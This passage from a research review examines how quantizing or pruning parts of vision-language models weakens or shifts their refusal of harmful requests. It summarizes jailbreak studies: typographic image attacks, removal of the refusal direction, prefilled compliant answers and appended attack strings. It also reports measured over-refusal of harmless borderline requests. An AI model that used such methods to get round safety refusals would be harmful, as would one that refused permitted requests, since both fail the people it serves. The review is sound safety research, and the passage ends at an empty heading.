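Researchers disagree about that earlier stage. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) argues that the image makes unsafe requests look safe to the model, an effect it calls *safety perception distortion*. When the researchers removed the shift caused by the image, the models classified requests as safe or unsafe about as accurately as they did with text alone. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that the model recognizes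 the harm but fails to refuse. They kept the harm explicit in the text and found that a simple probe could almost perfectly separate harmless inputs, refused inputs and successful jailbreaks. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings.

The warnings are suggestive, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), which tested ordinary visual questions, the middle layers of three models contained answers that the models didn't give, but patching whole layers showed no sign that this encoding caused the output. So it is too early to say that these models "know" a request is harmful when they answer it. In both accounts, though, the image moves the backbone's state away from refusal.

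### Features from the wrong encoder layer

If refusal depends on familiar inputs, changing the encoder's output should weaken refusal even when the image is harmless. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025; first version November 2024) tested this. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 24 layers, and the model normally uses the output of the second-to-last. The researchers instead sent an earlier layer's output through the usual projector to the backbone, which is possible because every layer's output has the same dimensions.

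They paired harmful text with harmless images and measured attack success with Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary visual questions.

| Encoder layers used | Small custom set | Red-team queries | AdvBench queries with photographs | Visual question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 75.4% | 53.8% | 83.3% | 24.8% |
| 9 to 16 | 70.0% | 49.3% | 53.5% | 47.3% |
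| 17 to 24 | 48.5% | 48.6% | 51.2% | 74.1% |

Attack success was highest with early-layer features on all three sets, though the difference was only about five points on the red-team queries. The custom set combines just ten prompts with ten images, so the large difference there may be less reliable.

Some of the additional answers flagged as unsafe also contain no harmful instructions. With features from layer 7, the model answered a request for bomb instructions by saying that it could make a bomb, but didn't explain how. Llama Guard classifies this answer as unsafe. A second scorer, trained on human preferences, gave early-layer answers better average scores than late-layer answers on all three sets. Early features seem to make the model agree to more requests, but its answers aren't necessarily more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

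The only difference was that the visual tokens no longer resembled those used to train the backbone. The images were harmless, and the request was in the text, which bypassed the encoder and reached the backbone unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show that the encoder's later layers contain a refusal mechanism.

Bachu and colleagues confirmed that the backbone could adapt. They froze the encoder and projector and trained only the backbone to respond safely to the intermediate features. Averaged over all layers, attack success fell from 64.6% to 38.0% on the custom set, from 50.6% to 10.5% on the red-team queries, and from 62.7% to 42.4% on the AdvBench queries. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions barely changed. Some of the new answers only expressed uncertainty about what the user wanted, so not all of the improvement came from clear refusals.

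Skipping layers changes an encoder far more than rounding its weights does. A 4-bit encoder still runs all its layers and should produce vectors much closer to the original encoder's, so these attack success rates aren't estimates for a quantized encoder.

### How written words get through the vision pathway

Typographic jailbreaks show that the vision pathway can deliver a harmful request without triggering the refusal that the same words would trigger as text. Gong and colleagues tested FigStep, the best-known example, on six older open models. The average attack success rate was 44.8% for plain-text questions and 82.5% for the typographic versions. Both figures use a lenient rule that counts an attack as successful if any of five tries works, and the 82.5% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

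One of the six models, the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama-2-Chat, is especially informative about the projector. Its developers trained only the projector, so the backbone kept its original safety training. On seven of the ten topics, the model gave harmful answers to 5.1% of the plain-text questions and 76.9% of the typographic ones. Erosion of the backbone's safety training can't explain this gap. The projector had learned to pass on what the words meant, but its output didn't trigger the backbone's refusal.

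Gong and colleagues also combined the words from the image and its accompanying prompt into a single text prompt. On a set of 50 questions, the attack success rate with this prompt was 60% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 30% for MiniGPT-4 and 0% for CogVLM. With the image, the rates were 92%, 90% and 82%. Attacks using the same information succeeded much more often when part of it arrived through the encoder. Wording also mattered, as another typographic version of the questions succeeded in only 0 to 26% of cases. Those low rates could reflect refusals or failures to answer.

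Inside the backbone, plain-text versions of benign and prohibited questions formed separate groups, while the typographic versions overlapped. *MMAligner* similarly finds that harmful inputs lie closer to harmless ones when they include images. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports a similar gap with four kinds of visual attack and concludes that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to harmful intent in images.

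To see what the projector passes on, Ren and colleagues replaced each visual token with the closest word token in the backbone's vocabulary. For a typographic image in LLaVA-1.5, the resulting 24-by-24 grid contained related fragments such as "method", "illegal" and "organ", although the model couldn't read out the text when asked. The researchers infer that the projector passes on the text's meaning even when it loses the exact words.

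That could be right, but one grid is weak evidence, because a few related words might appear by chance among 576 positions. The earlier work on object tokens found that the vectors leaving LLaVA's projector match nothing meaningful in the vocabulary. Images of text may behave differently from photographs, and comparing many typographic images with unrelated ones would help settle the question.

Ren and colleagues then classified the models' answers to FigStep inputs. In a partial refusal, the model declines the request but still gives some useful guidance. In an "off-task" answer, it neither refuses nor follows the instruction.

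| Model | Clear or soft refusal | Partial refusal | Off-task | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 52% | 24% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 10% | 2% | 84% | 4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 30% | 2% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18% | 22% | 0% | 60% |

They suggest that a built-in ability to read text makes models more resistant, but their results don't support this as a general rule. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 both read typographic images well, yet Qwen2.5-VL gave harmful answers most often and InternVL2.5 refused most often. Llama's low rate of harmful answers comes mostly from going off-task. A model that can read a request has the chance to refuse it, but whether it does depends on the backbone's training.

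Making the letters in an image harder to read may not do much to prevent attacks. When Gong and colleagues added strong noise to the images, attack success stayed at 92% for LLaVA and fell only from 90% to 86% for MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 76% for CogVLM. Large, high-contrast letters are hard to obscure, so an encoder moderately damaged by compression might still pass them on.

### The same blank image can raise or lower refusal

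In LLaVA-1.5, an image makes refusal less likely, but adding an image can also make refusal more likely. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank white image to otherwise unchanged requests. They measured how often models refused borderline requests, which sound sensitive but are harmless, and how often they gave harmful answers to harmful requests. Each row compares the same model with and without the image.

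| Model | Harmless borderline requests refused, no image → blank image | Harmful answers, no image → blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |

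LLaVA-1.5-7B moved 39 points in the same direction as Pixtral. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on borderline requests rose by about 30 points when the researchers ran it themselves with no filter, so a filter on the company's servers could explain the increase only in the hosted models. Two older models from the same family changed by only 8 points and 1 point. Training differences between versions probably determine whether an image acts as a warning sign, an unfamiliar input or neither.

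Image details unrelated to the request also affected refusals. Changing a blank image from white to black raised Gemini Flash-Lite's refusals of borderline requests by 22 points. Enlarging a blank image from 256 to 1,536 pixels on a side raised Qwen3-VL's by 16 points. The larger image has more visual tokens, so the researchers tested whether a longer input alone would have the same effect. They added an equal amount of neutral text to the request instead, and this didn't raise refusals.

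This sensitivity makes the effects of compression harder to predict. If small changes in the visual tokens can raise or lower refusal rates, damage to the encoder might increase refusals in one model and reduce them in another. An increase might also include over-refusal, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These experiments changed the image, not the encoder, so they don't establish how large the effect of compression would be.

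### When the evidence is there but the answer isn't

A model can decline to answer a visual question even when the image still influences its output. Gupta and Chakraborty used cautious instructions that made models decline harmless visual questions, and measured how much the image still mattered. They compared the score of the answer's first word when the model was given the original image and when it was given a corrupted one. The difference persisted when the model declined to answer.

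When the direction associated with abstaining was subtracted from the backbone's state, Qwen3-VL-8B's abstentions on one set of everyday visual questions fell from 32% to 9%. Correct answers rose from 63% to 81%, and wrong ones from 5% to 10%. Most of the recovered answers were therefore right, which suggests that the visual evidence had already been available.

The results were much weaker on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. Abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, but correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong answers by 30, which is about what guessing would produce. Abstaining may have been right in those cases, and the image's influence on the model's first word doesn't prove that the model had the right answer.

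The experiment does show, at least for harmless questions, that visual evidence and the decision to answer can come apart.

### Two different jobs

The vision pathway contributes to safety in two ways. It supplies evidence of harm, such as the identity of a dangerous device or the letters of a typographic jailbreak. It also keeps the visual tokens in a range where the backbone's refusal mechanism works, which matters even when the image is harmless, such as a holiday photo attached to a harmful text request.

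Clearer visual evidence of harm doesn't always lead to more refusals. Wei and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B harmful text with related images and varied the noise in the images. The clearer the harmful image, the more often the model gave a harmful answer. The visual evidence was reaching the backbone, but it seems to have made the model more likely to answer. In a model like this, an encoder that lost some detail might even reduce harmful answers.

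Testing different inputs can help separate the two jobs. If compressing the encoder reduces refusals of harmful text paired with an ordinary photograph, lost evidence of harm can't be the cause, because the photograph contained none. If it reduces refusals only when the harm is in the picture, the next step is to check whether the model can still describe what the picture shows.

Captioning scores can help show whether the encoder and projector convey what an image contains, since a model that can't describe a device probably can't recognize it as dangerous. They are much less informative about whether the backbone will refuse. LLaVA-1.5 describes ordinary photographs well, yet adding a blank image makes it answer most of the VLSafe queries that it refuses as text. The range of visual tokens that a backbone can describe is evidently wider than the range in which it reliably refuses, so compressing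 the encoder or projector could weaken refusals even if the model still describes images well. Dropping the visual tokens furthest from the text space might instead make refusals more reliable.

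## What does compressing the language backbone do to refusal?

Compressing the backbone can weaken refusal directly, because it changes the weights that turn a harmful request into a refusal. Most of the evidence comes from text-only language models, where rounding weights to 8 bits usually changes refusal very little. The effect of rounding to 4 bits varies a lot from one compressed copy to another, and the losses are generally larger at 3 bits and below. The effect of pruning depends mainly on how the weights to remove are chosen.

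### What happens to the refusal direction

In many text-only chat models, refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal state. Researchers find it by averaging the state over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtracting:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Removing this direction makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for the direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after compression. They quantized the models with AWQ and with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method. They also pruned half the weights, either by size or with Wanda.

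A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. To see how far it had moved, they computed its cosine similarity with the original, which is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. It was at least 0.99 after quantization but only 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning. They also tested the pruned models on 100 harmful requests, with and without an added string of text designed to break refusals:

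| Model | Pruning at 50% | Sample text for Wanda | Cosine with original | Attack success, plain request | Attack success, with added string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | – | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda | Refusals of harmful requests | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda | Ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B | By size | – | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | – | 1 | 1% | 1% |
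| Llama-3-8B | Wanda | Refusals of harmful requests | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda | Ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shift in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. Their numbers don't fit this well. Two of the pruned Llama-2 models have almost the same cosine, 0.35 and 0.34, but attack success rates of 17% and 60%. Of the two pruned Llama-3 models, the one whose direction moved less is less safe. Some of the low cosines may also come from the method, which selects the best token position separately for each model. For the pruned Llama-2 models, it selected a different position than for the original.

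Quantized models give a stronger reason for doubt. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a cosine similarity above 0.97 between the refusal directions before and after quantization in every AWQ and GPTQ model tested, yet refusal rates in some of them fell by more than 50 percentage points. A model can evidently keep its refusal direction and still fail to refuse, perhaps because a harmful request no longer moves the model's internal state far enough in that direction.

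### Refusal at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Kadadekar compared six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Most of the compressed copies were in GGUF, a file format often used to run models on personal computers. Their refusal rates changed by less than 3 points from 8 bits down to the common 4-bit version, Q4_K_M, according to an AI judge. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved all seven.

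The safest compression method depends on the model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, scored answers to 1,067 difficult safety questions. At 4 bits, QUIK kept Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers at about 93% but lowered Mistral-7B's from 84.8% to 76.4%, while AWQ lowered Llama's share more than Mistral's. Human raters also examined a 2-bit Llama and found that unsafe answers had risen from 7.4% to 13.5%, and garbled or repetitive ones from 0.7% to 6.3%.

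Some of the reported damage comes from how responses are scored. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests. After the models' weights were rounded to 4 bits with NF4, the refusal rate measured by a search for refusal phrases fell by 4.7 percentage points. The rate of harmful answers, calibrated against human labels, rose by only 2.6 points. An earlier version of the search missed many refusals from one model family because they contained a curly apostrophe.

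Below 4 bits, the damage tends to grow. In *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat quantized with AWQ rose from 10.5% at 8 bits to 17.4% at 4 bits, 29.5% at 3 bits and 38.6% at 2 bits. In the paper's other experiments, 8-bit AWQ did more damage than most studies find, raising attack success by another 3 to 16 points across six sampling settings that already weakened refusal.

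Quantization can also make a model comply less. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% at full precision. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. But when the test supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

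| Study | Model | Compression | What was measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Four models | GGUF, 8-bit | Refusal rate, AI judge | At most 2.6 points either way |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit | Compliance with jailbreaks | −1.3 points, not significant |
| Kadadekar | Six models | GGUF, Q4_K_M | Refusal rate, AI judge | At most 2.7 points either way |
| Kadadekar | Five models | AWQ, 4-bit | Refusal rate, AI judge | Up to 57 points |
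| Abbas and colleagues | Eight small models | NF4, 4-bit | Harmful answers | +2.6 points on average |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4-bit | Safe answers | −3.6 points |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | Default 4-bit | Compliance with jailbreaks | −10.3 points |
| Kadadekar | Six models | GGUF, 3-bit | Refusal rate, AI judge | At most 8.2 points either way |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | AWQ, 3-bit | Attack success | +12.1 points from 4-bit |
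| Chhabra and Khalili | Llama-3-8B | Wanda, 50% | Attack success | +3 points |
| Chhabra and Khalili | Llama-2-7B | Pruning by size, 50% | Attack success | +44 points |

Kadadekar's second measure of refusal, which doesn't use the AI judge, showed larger losses for some copies, including 62 points for one AWQ model and 14 points for one 3-bit model. The tests differ too much to rank methods across studies. The pruning results are also limited, covering only two models and 100 requests.

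### Why 4-bit copies differ

Studies can disagree about how much compression reduces refusal, even in the same model. Abbas and colleagues found that NF4 changed Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate by only 0.4 points, whereas Kadadekar measured drops of 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. Both used requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. For Llama-3.2-3B, Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered refusal by 23 points, but Kaya found no significant effect of AWQ on that model's compliance with jailbreaks. Kaya used different prompts and software, either of which could explain the disagreement.

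Kaya also tested whether the size of the rounding error determines what happens. If W is the original weights and Q(W) the rounded ones, the error is

E = Q(W) − W

To test whether any disturbance as large as the 4-bit compression error, E, would affect refusal in the same way, Kaya replaced E with a shuffled version or with random noise of the same overall size. On average, these replacements raised harmful continuations by only 0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered compliance by only 1.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B, much smaller effects than those of the real errors. Reversing the sign of E appeared to reverse its effect in both models, though neither reversal was statistically significant by itself.

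Kaya's results show that the specific rounding error in a 4-bit copy can push refusal consistently in one direction. This can happen even though random errors in a neuron's inputs mostly cancel, which is one reason to expect refusal to survive rounding. Even half of Llama's rounding error lowered compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text, so a standard quality check would probably miss the shift.

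The closeness of the original decision matters too. *QuantiBias* (2026) models quantization as noise that can reverse a decision. If m is the decision's margin, meaning its distance from the point where the answer would change, and σ is the typical size of the noise, the probability of a reversal is

P = Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the margin is three times the noise at 4 bits. The probability is then about 0.1%. Removing a bit roughly doubles the noise, so it rises to about 7% at 3 bits and 23% at 2 bits. A decision with a small margin can change much sooner.

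This would explain why refusal of openly harmful requests held up in *QuantiBias* while bias in open-ended answers got worse. It also fits Kaya's tests, which used jailbreaks and partly written answers to make refusal less certain. It explains Kadadekar's large AWQ losses less well, because those occurred on direct requests. Perhaps the affected models already had small margins, or the rounding error happened to push against refusal.

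### Does refusal depend on a small share of the weights?

In 2024, Boyi Wei and colleagues reported that safety-related components of aligned language models occupy only a small share of the weights. If so, pruning guided by ordinary text could delete most of the weights that support refusal.

Chhabra and Khalili's results partly support this. Wanda pruning did less damage when its sample text included refusals of harmful requests. Across two models and four tests, attacks succeeded less often than with a sample of ordinary instructions in seven comparisons and equally often in the eighth. But the sample and the test requests came from the same collection, so the advantage might be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

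Sparsity doesn't imply the same weakness under quantization, because rounding usually leaves each weight close to its original value. But Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety received 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons. The imbalance appeared across the compressed models in general, so it didn't predict which would stop refusing.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) provides evidence that 4-bit rounding can leave the recognition of harm almost intact. The study measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, defined as the distance between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Rounding to 4 bits changed this separation by at most 4.4%.

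This is more reassuring about recognition than about refusal. Across 14 models, those with greater separation tended to comply with harmful requests less often, but the correlation was only moderate, at −0.55. One model fine-tuned to remove its safeguards complied with 97% of harmful requests despite still having a large separation. The rounding test covered only one model, and the 4.4% figure has no uncertainty estimate.

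Pruning can even make a model refuse more. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for weights that help a model write harmful answers. They scored each weight as

I = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is small when the model is likely to produce a given harmful answer. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. They removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks.

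Removing 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers to several kinds of jailbreak. The pruned models went back to refusing even when the test supplied the opening of a harmful answer. They also refused more of the harmless requests, including some for financial advice, so a few of the removed weights had probably been suppressing refusal.

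The experiment shows that pruning doesn't always weaken refusal. Removing weights that support refusal should weaken it, but removing weights that support harmful answers can strengthen it. Removing random weights of similar size didn't strengthen refusal, so ordinary pruning is unlikely to do so.

### Compressing the key-value cache

Engineers can also leave the backbone's weights unchanged and compress its key-value cache. For every token, each attention block computes two vectors, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to decide how much of each earlier value to use. The cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

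In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each token adds 32 × 2 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers to the cache, or about half a megabyte at 16 bits. An image's 576 visual tokens therefore take up about 300 megabytes. Rounding the cache to 4 bits would reduce this to about 75 megabytes, plus a small amount for storing the rounding ranges. The saving grows with longer conversations and more simultaneous users.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) found in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that rounding the KV cache to fewer bits can severely weaken refusal in text-only models. They measured the share of originally refused requests that each model complied with after rounding. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1 lost 1.7% at 3 bits and 58.1% at 2 bits. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2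 bits.

Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but it had already stopped working properly at 6 bits, where its perplexity was about 1,800 times the original. The lost refusals therefore reflect a general breakdown, which an ordinary quality test would catch. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B mostly lost the ability to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. It complied with more than half of the unsafe requests it had refused before compression, and it refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%.

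Even an 8-bit cache can reduce refusals, depending on the number format. Qwen lost only 0.2% of its refusals with evenly spaced 8-bit values, but it lost 7.1% and 30.3% with two 8-bit floating-point formats available in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. These formats use some of their bits to cover a wider range of values, which leaves fewer for precision.

Xu and colleagues trace part of the problem to a few channels (positions in the key and value vectors) whose numbers are unusually large. Suppose one channel spans a range of 100 and another spans a range of 1. If both share 16 levels, the levels are about 6.7 apart, and nearly all the variation in the smaller channel disappears, along with any refusal signal it carries. At Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer, giving each channel its own range preserved 77% of the refusals that would otherwise have been lost. Separate ranges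 help less when the refusal signal is in the large channels.

### Toxicity, bias and hallucination in LLaVA

In *LVLM-Compress-Bench*, Kundu, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues (2025) compressed the language backbone of four LLaVA vision-language models and left the image encoder and projector unchanged. They rounded the weights to 4 or 3 bits with AWQ and the key-value cache to 8, 4 or 2 bits with several methods. They did not test whether the models refuse harmful requests.

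The tests did cover hallucination, which here means claiming to see things that aren't in the image or misreading what is there. The results for the cache depended heavily on the method. In the table, "shared range" means one set of levels for a whole block of numbers, and "groups of 128" means a separate set for each group of 128 numbers. Higher scores are better.

| Cache precision | Rounding | LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE | LLaVA-1.5-7B, HallusionBench | LLaVA-1.6-13B, HallusionBench |
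|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | None | 88.2 | 36.4 | 37.9 |
| 4-bit | Shared range | 51.8 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| 4-bit | Groups of 128 | 88.4 | 37.8 | 38.2 |
| 2-bit | Shared range | 51.5 | No usable score | 3.1 |
| 2-bit | Groups of 128 | 88.7 | 34.3 | 39.3 |

A 2-bit cache with small quantization groups preserved these scores far better than a 4-bit cache with a shared range. Toxicity and bias scores followed a similar pattern, staying close to the original even at 2 bits when the quantization groups were small. Kundu and colleagues measured whether pictures of some social groups drew more toxic text than pictures of others, and whether the models linked gender or race with occupation, crime or status.

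Shared-range rounding seemed to reduce some kinds of bias and stereotyping, but mostly because the models gave wrong or empty answers. Like incoherent answers to harmful requests, these aren't evidence that a model has become safer.

The weights were more sensitive to quantization than the cache. A model with 4-bit weights and a 2-bit cache was about as toxic as the original, but reducing the weights below 4 bits changed the scores considerably. These results can't replace a refusal test, because a model can describe every social group politely and still explain how to build a weapon.

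### What carries over to requests with images

Compression that weakens refusal of harmful text should often weaken refusal of harmful images too. Disabling safety neurons found with text also made vision-language models refuse fewer harmful pictures, so the two kinds of refusal rely on at least some of the same neurons. Models probably also use these neurons to refuse typographic jailbreaks, provided the backbone recognizes the words in the image as a harmful request.

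Images may also make refusal more sensitive to compression. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding an image moved many harmful requests out of the region where the model normally refuses. Some of the requests still inside may have been close to the boundary, where a small rounding error could stop the model from refusing. Rounding errors could also push other requests back into the region, so the refusal rate wouldn't necessarily fall.

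The size of the effect doesn't carry over from one model to another. Training a language model to use images usually changes its weights, and therefore its rounding errors. Since Kaya found that refusal depends on the specific error, testing a 4-bit language model for safety doesn't establish that a 4-bit vision-language model built from it is safe. The effect also depends on the original refusal rate. Before compression, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused almost none of the unsafe MM-SafetyBench inputs with images, so compression could hardly lower its refusal rate on that test. A small change there wouldn't show how compression affects models that refuse more often.

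Kundu and colleagues calibrated AWQ on ordinary text, which contains no visual tokens. If some weights support refusal only when an image is present, nothing in that data would lead AWQ to preserve them, and pruning with text-only samples could remove them entirely.

The effect of cache compression is the hardest to extrapolate because, in a vision-language model, it isn't purely backbone compression. In the earlier bedroom example, 96% of the initial cache comes from the image, so rounding the cache could damage the refusal signal, the visual evidence of harm, or both.

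## What does compressing the image encoder or projector do to safety?

Compressing the encoder or projector could make a vision-language model more or less likely to give harmful answers, and few experiments have measured which happens. Most tests use captioning or question answering. In those tests, models usually perform well with 8-bit encoders and often with 4-bit ones, and rounding the projector's weights makes almost no difference. These tests help estimate how much visual information survives compression, but they don't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

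### How much capability depends on each part

Das and colleagues quantized parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B and an older model, BLIP-2, separately and in combination, using 2 to 8 bits per weight. They left LLaVA's projector at full precision. BLIP-2 replaces the simple projector with a Q-Former, a small transformer that condenses the encoder's output into a fixed number of tokens.

They recorded the task score for each combination of bit widths and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the score from the bit widths. They then measured in three ways how much the predictions depended on each part:

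- The forest's built-in measure adds up how much the spread in scores shrinks when the trees split on that part's bit width.
- Permutation importance is the loss of predictive accuracy when that part's bit widths are shuffled among the configurations.
- SHAP values divide each prediction among the parts, by averaging what each part's bit width adds to every possible combination of the others.

They scaled each measure to add up to 100% and averaged the three. The percentages below are rounded.

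| Model and task | Method | Encoder | Q-Former | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, questions (VQAv2) | GPTQ | 28 | – | 72 |
| LLaVA, questions (GQA) | GPTQ | 21 | – | 79 |
| LLaVA, questions (VQAv2) | AWQ | 6 | – | 94 |
| LLaVA, questions (GQA) | AWQ | 5 | – | 95 |
| BLIP-2, questions (VQAv2) | GPTQ | 25 | 2 | 73 |
| BLIP-2, captions | GPTQ | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| BLIP-2, captions | AWQ | 17 | 3 | 81 |

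The language backbone matters much more than the image encoder for question answering, but the two matter about equally for BLIP-2 captioning under GPTQ. Per weight, the encoder matters roughly six to nine times as much as the backbone in LLaVA under GPTQ, because it holds only 4.3% of the model's weights.

These percentages are shares of the variation in scores across all the tested configurations, including 2-bit ones, where a part may have stopped working altogether. Rounding the encoder could therefore still do harm even though the backbone's share is 94%, and that figure is of little use for choosing between 4 and 8 bits. The shares would probably be different for refusal, which none of these tasks measures.

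A more direct comparison quantizes each part alone, to the same number of bits. *Bi-VLM* (2025) did this at about 1 bit per weight, an extreme setting. In one model, the score on a test of visual perception fell from 1,447 to 1,095 with only the encoder quantized and to 1,098 with only the backbone quantized. Quantizing both lowered it to 653, a larger drop than the two separate drops combined. On a test that needed more reasoning, quantizing the backbone lowered the score more, from 341 to 248, compared with 302 for the encoder.

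The encoder seems much less fragile at milder settings. *Quant Experts* (2026) used a method designed for vision-language models to quantize the encoder, connector and backbone of Qwen2-VL-2B to 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, and reports negligible losses. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on MME, a benchmark with a maximum score of 2,800. In LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, quantizing the backbone lowered the score by 220 points, while quantizing the encoder or the projector changed it by at most 7.

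The backbone was compressed to 4 bits and the encoder and projector only to 8, so these results don't show that the backbone is more fragile. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, because rounding the encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B lowered the model's score by 48 points on one Jetson board, a small computer for running models on devices, and raised it by 45 on another. The 8-bit encoders also took up to 4.7 times as long to run as the originals, so engineers may have little reason to compress them this way.

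### The projector is important but not fragile

In the *Bi-VLM* test, quantizing only the projector changed the perception score by less than one point. But Elluru and colleagues found that the projector, or the cross-attention that does a similar job in BLIP-VQA, influenced answers to visual questions more than any other component outside the language model. They tested this by replacing activations inside the network and measuring how much this restored the correct answer.

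The two results are compatible. All the information from the image passes through the projector, so replacing its output changes nearly everything the backbone receives about the image, while rounding its weights changes that output only slightly. The projector's robustness to rounding is also less surprising given the earlier finding that many different projector weights work about equally well for captioning.

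Refusal may still be more sensitive than captioning to projector compression. Finding out would require testing refusal in a model whose projector has been compressed, for example by pruning.

### Score changes behind unchanged answers

Compression can also lower a model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. They compared the effect of compression to that of replacing every visual token with the same average token, which removes the picture's content.

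Let g be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". With two possible answers, their measure is essentially

PRS = (g_compressed − g_original) / (g_average − g_original)

where g_average comes from the uncompressed model with average tokens. Suppose g is 3 for the original model, −1 with average tokens and 2.6 after compression. The PRS is then (2.6 − 3) / (−1 − 3) = 0.1. The model still answers "yes", but compression has moved it a tenth of the way towards the answer it would give without the picture.

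Rounding all the weights to 4 bits changed only 265 of the 9,000 answers. On the questions where replacing the tokens made a measurable difference, the mean PRS was 0.076 at 4 bits and 0.009 at 8 bits.

Saha and colleagues then returned selected parts of the 4-bit model to 8 bits. This comparison covers all 9,000 questions and counts only shifts towards the average-token output, so its numbers are higher:

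| Weights | Average shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All at 4 bits | 0.241 | 85.9% |
| Encoder at 8 bits, the rest at 4 | 0.167 | 85.6% |
| All at 8 bits | 0.032 | 86.1% |

Restoring the encoder alone achieved about 35% of the improvement from restoring the whole model. Restoring the first eight blocks of the backbone, which have about five times as many weights as the encoder, only reduced the shift to about 0.20. This suggests that encoder precision can matter even when accuracy doesn't improve.

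The measure is fragile, though. With a plain gray image instead of average tokens, the 4-bit shift was close to zero or slightly negative. The answers that changed matched the average-token answer no more often than chance. The ranking of individual blocks was also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.31 between two halves of the questions. This evidence is too weak to conclude that a 4-bit model uses less information from the image.

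A similar shift could make the model answer a request it would otherwise barely refuse. But the 9,000 questions contain no harmful requests, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### What a quantized encoder gets wrong

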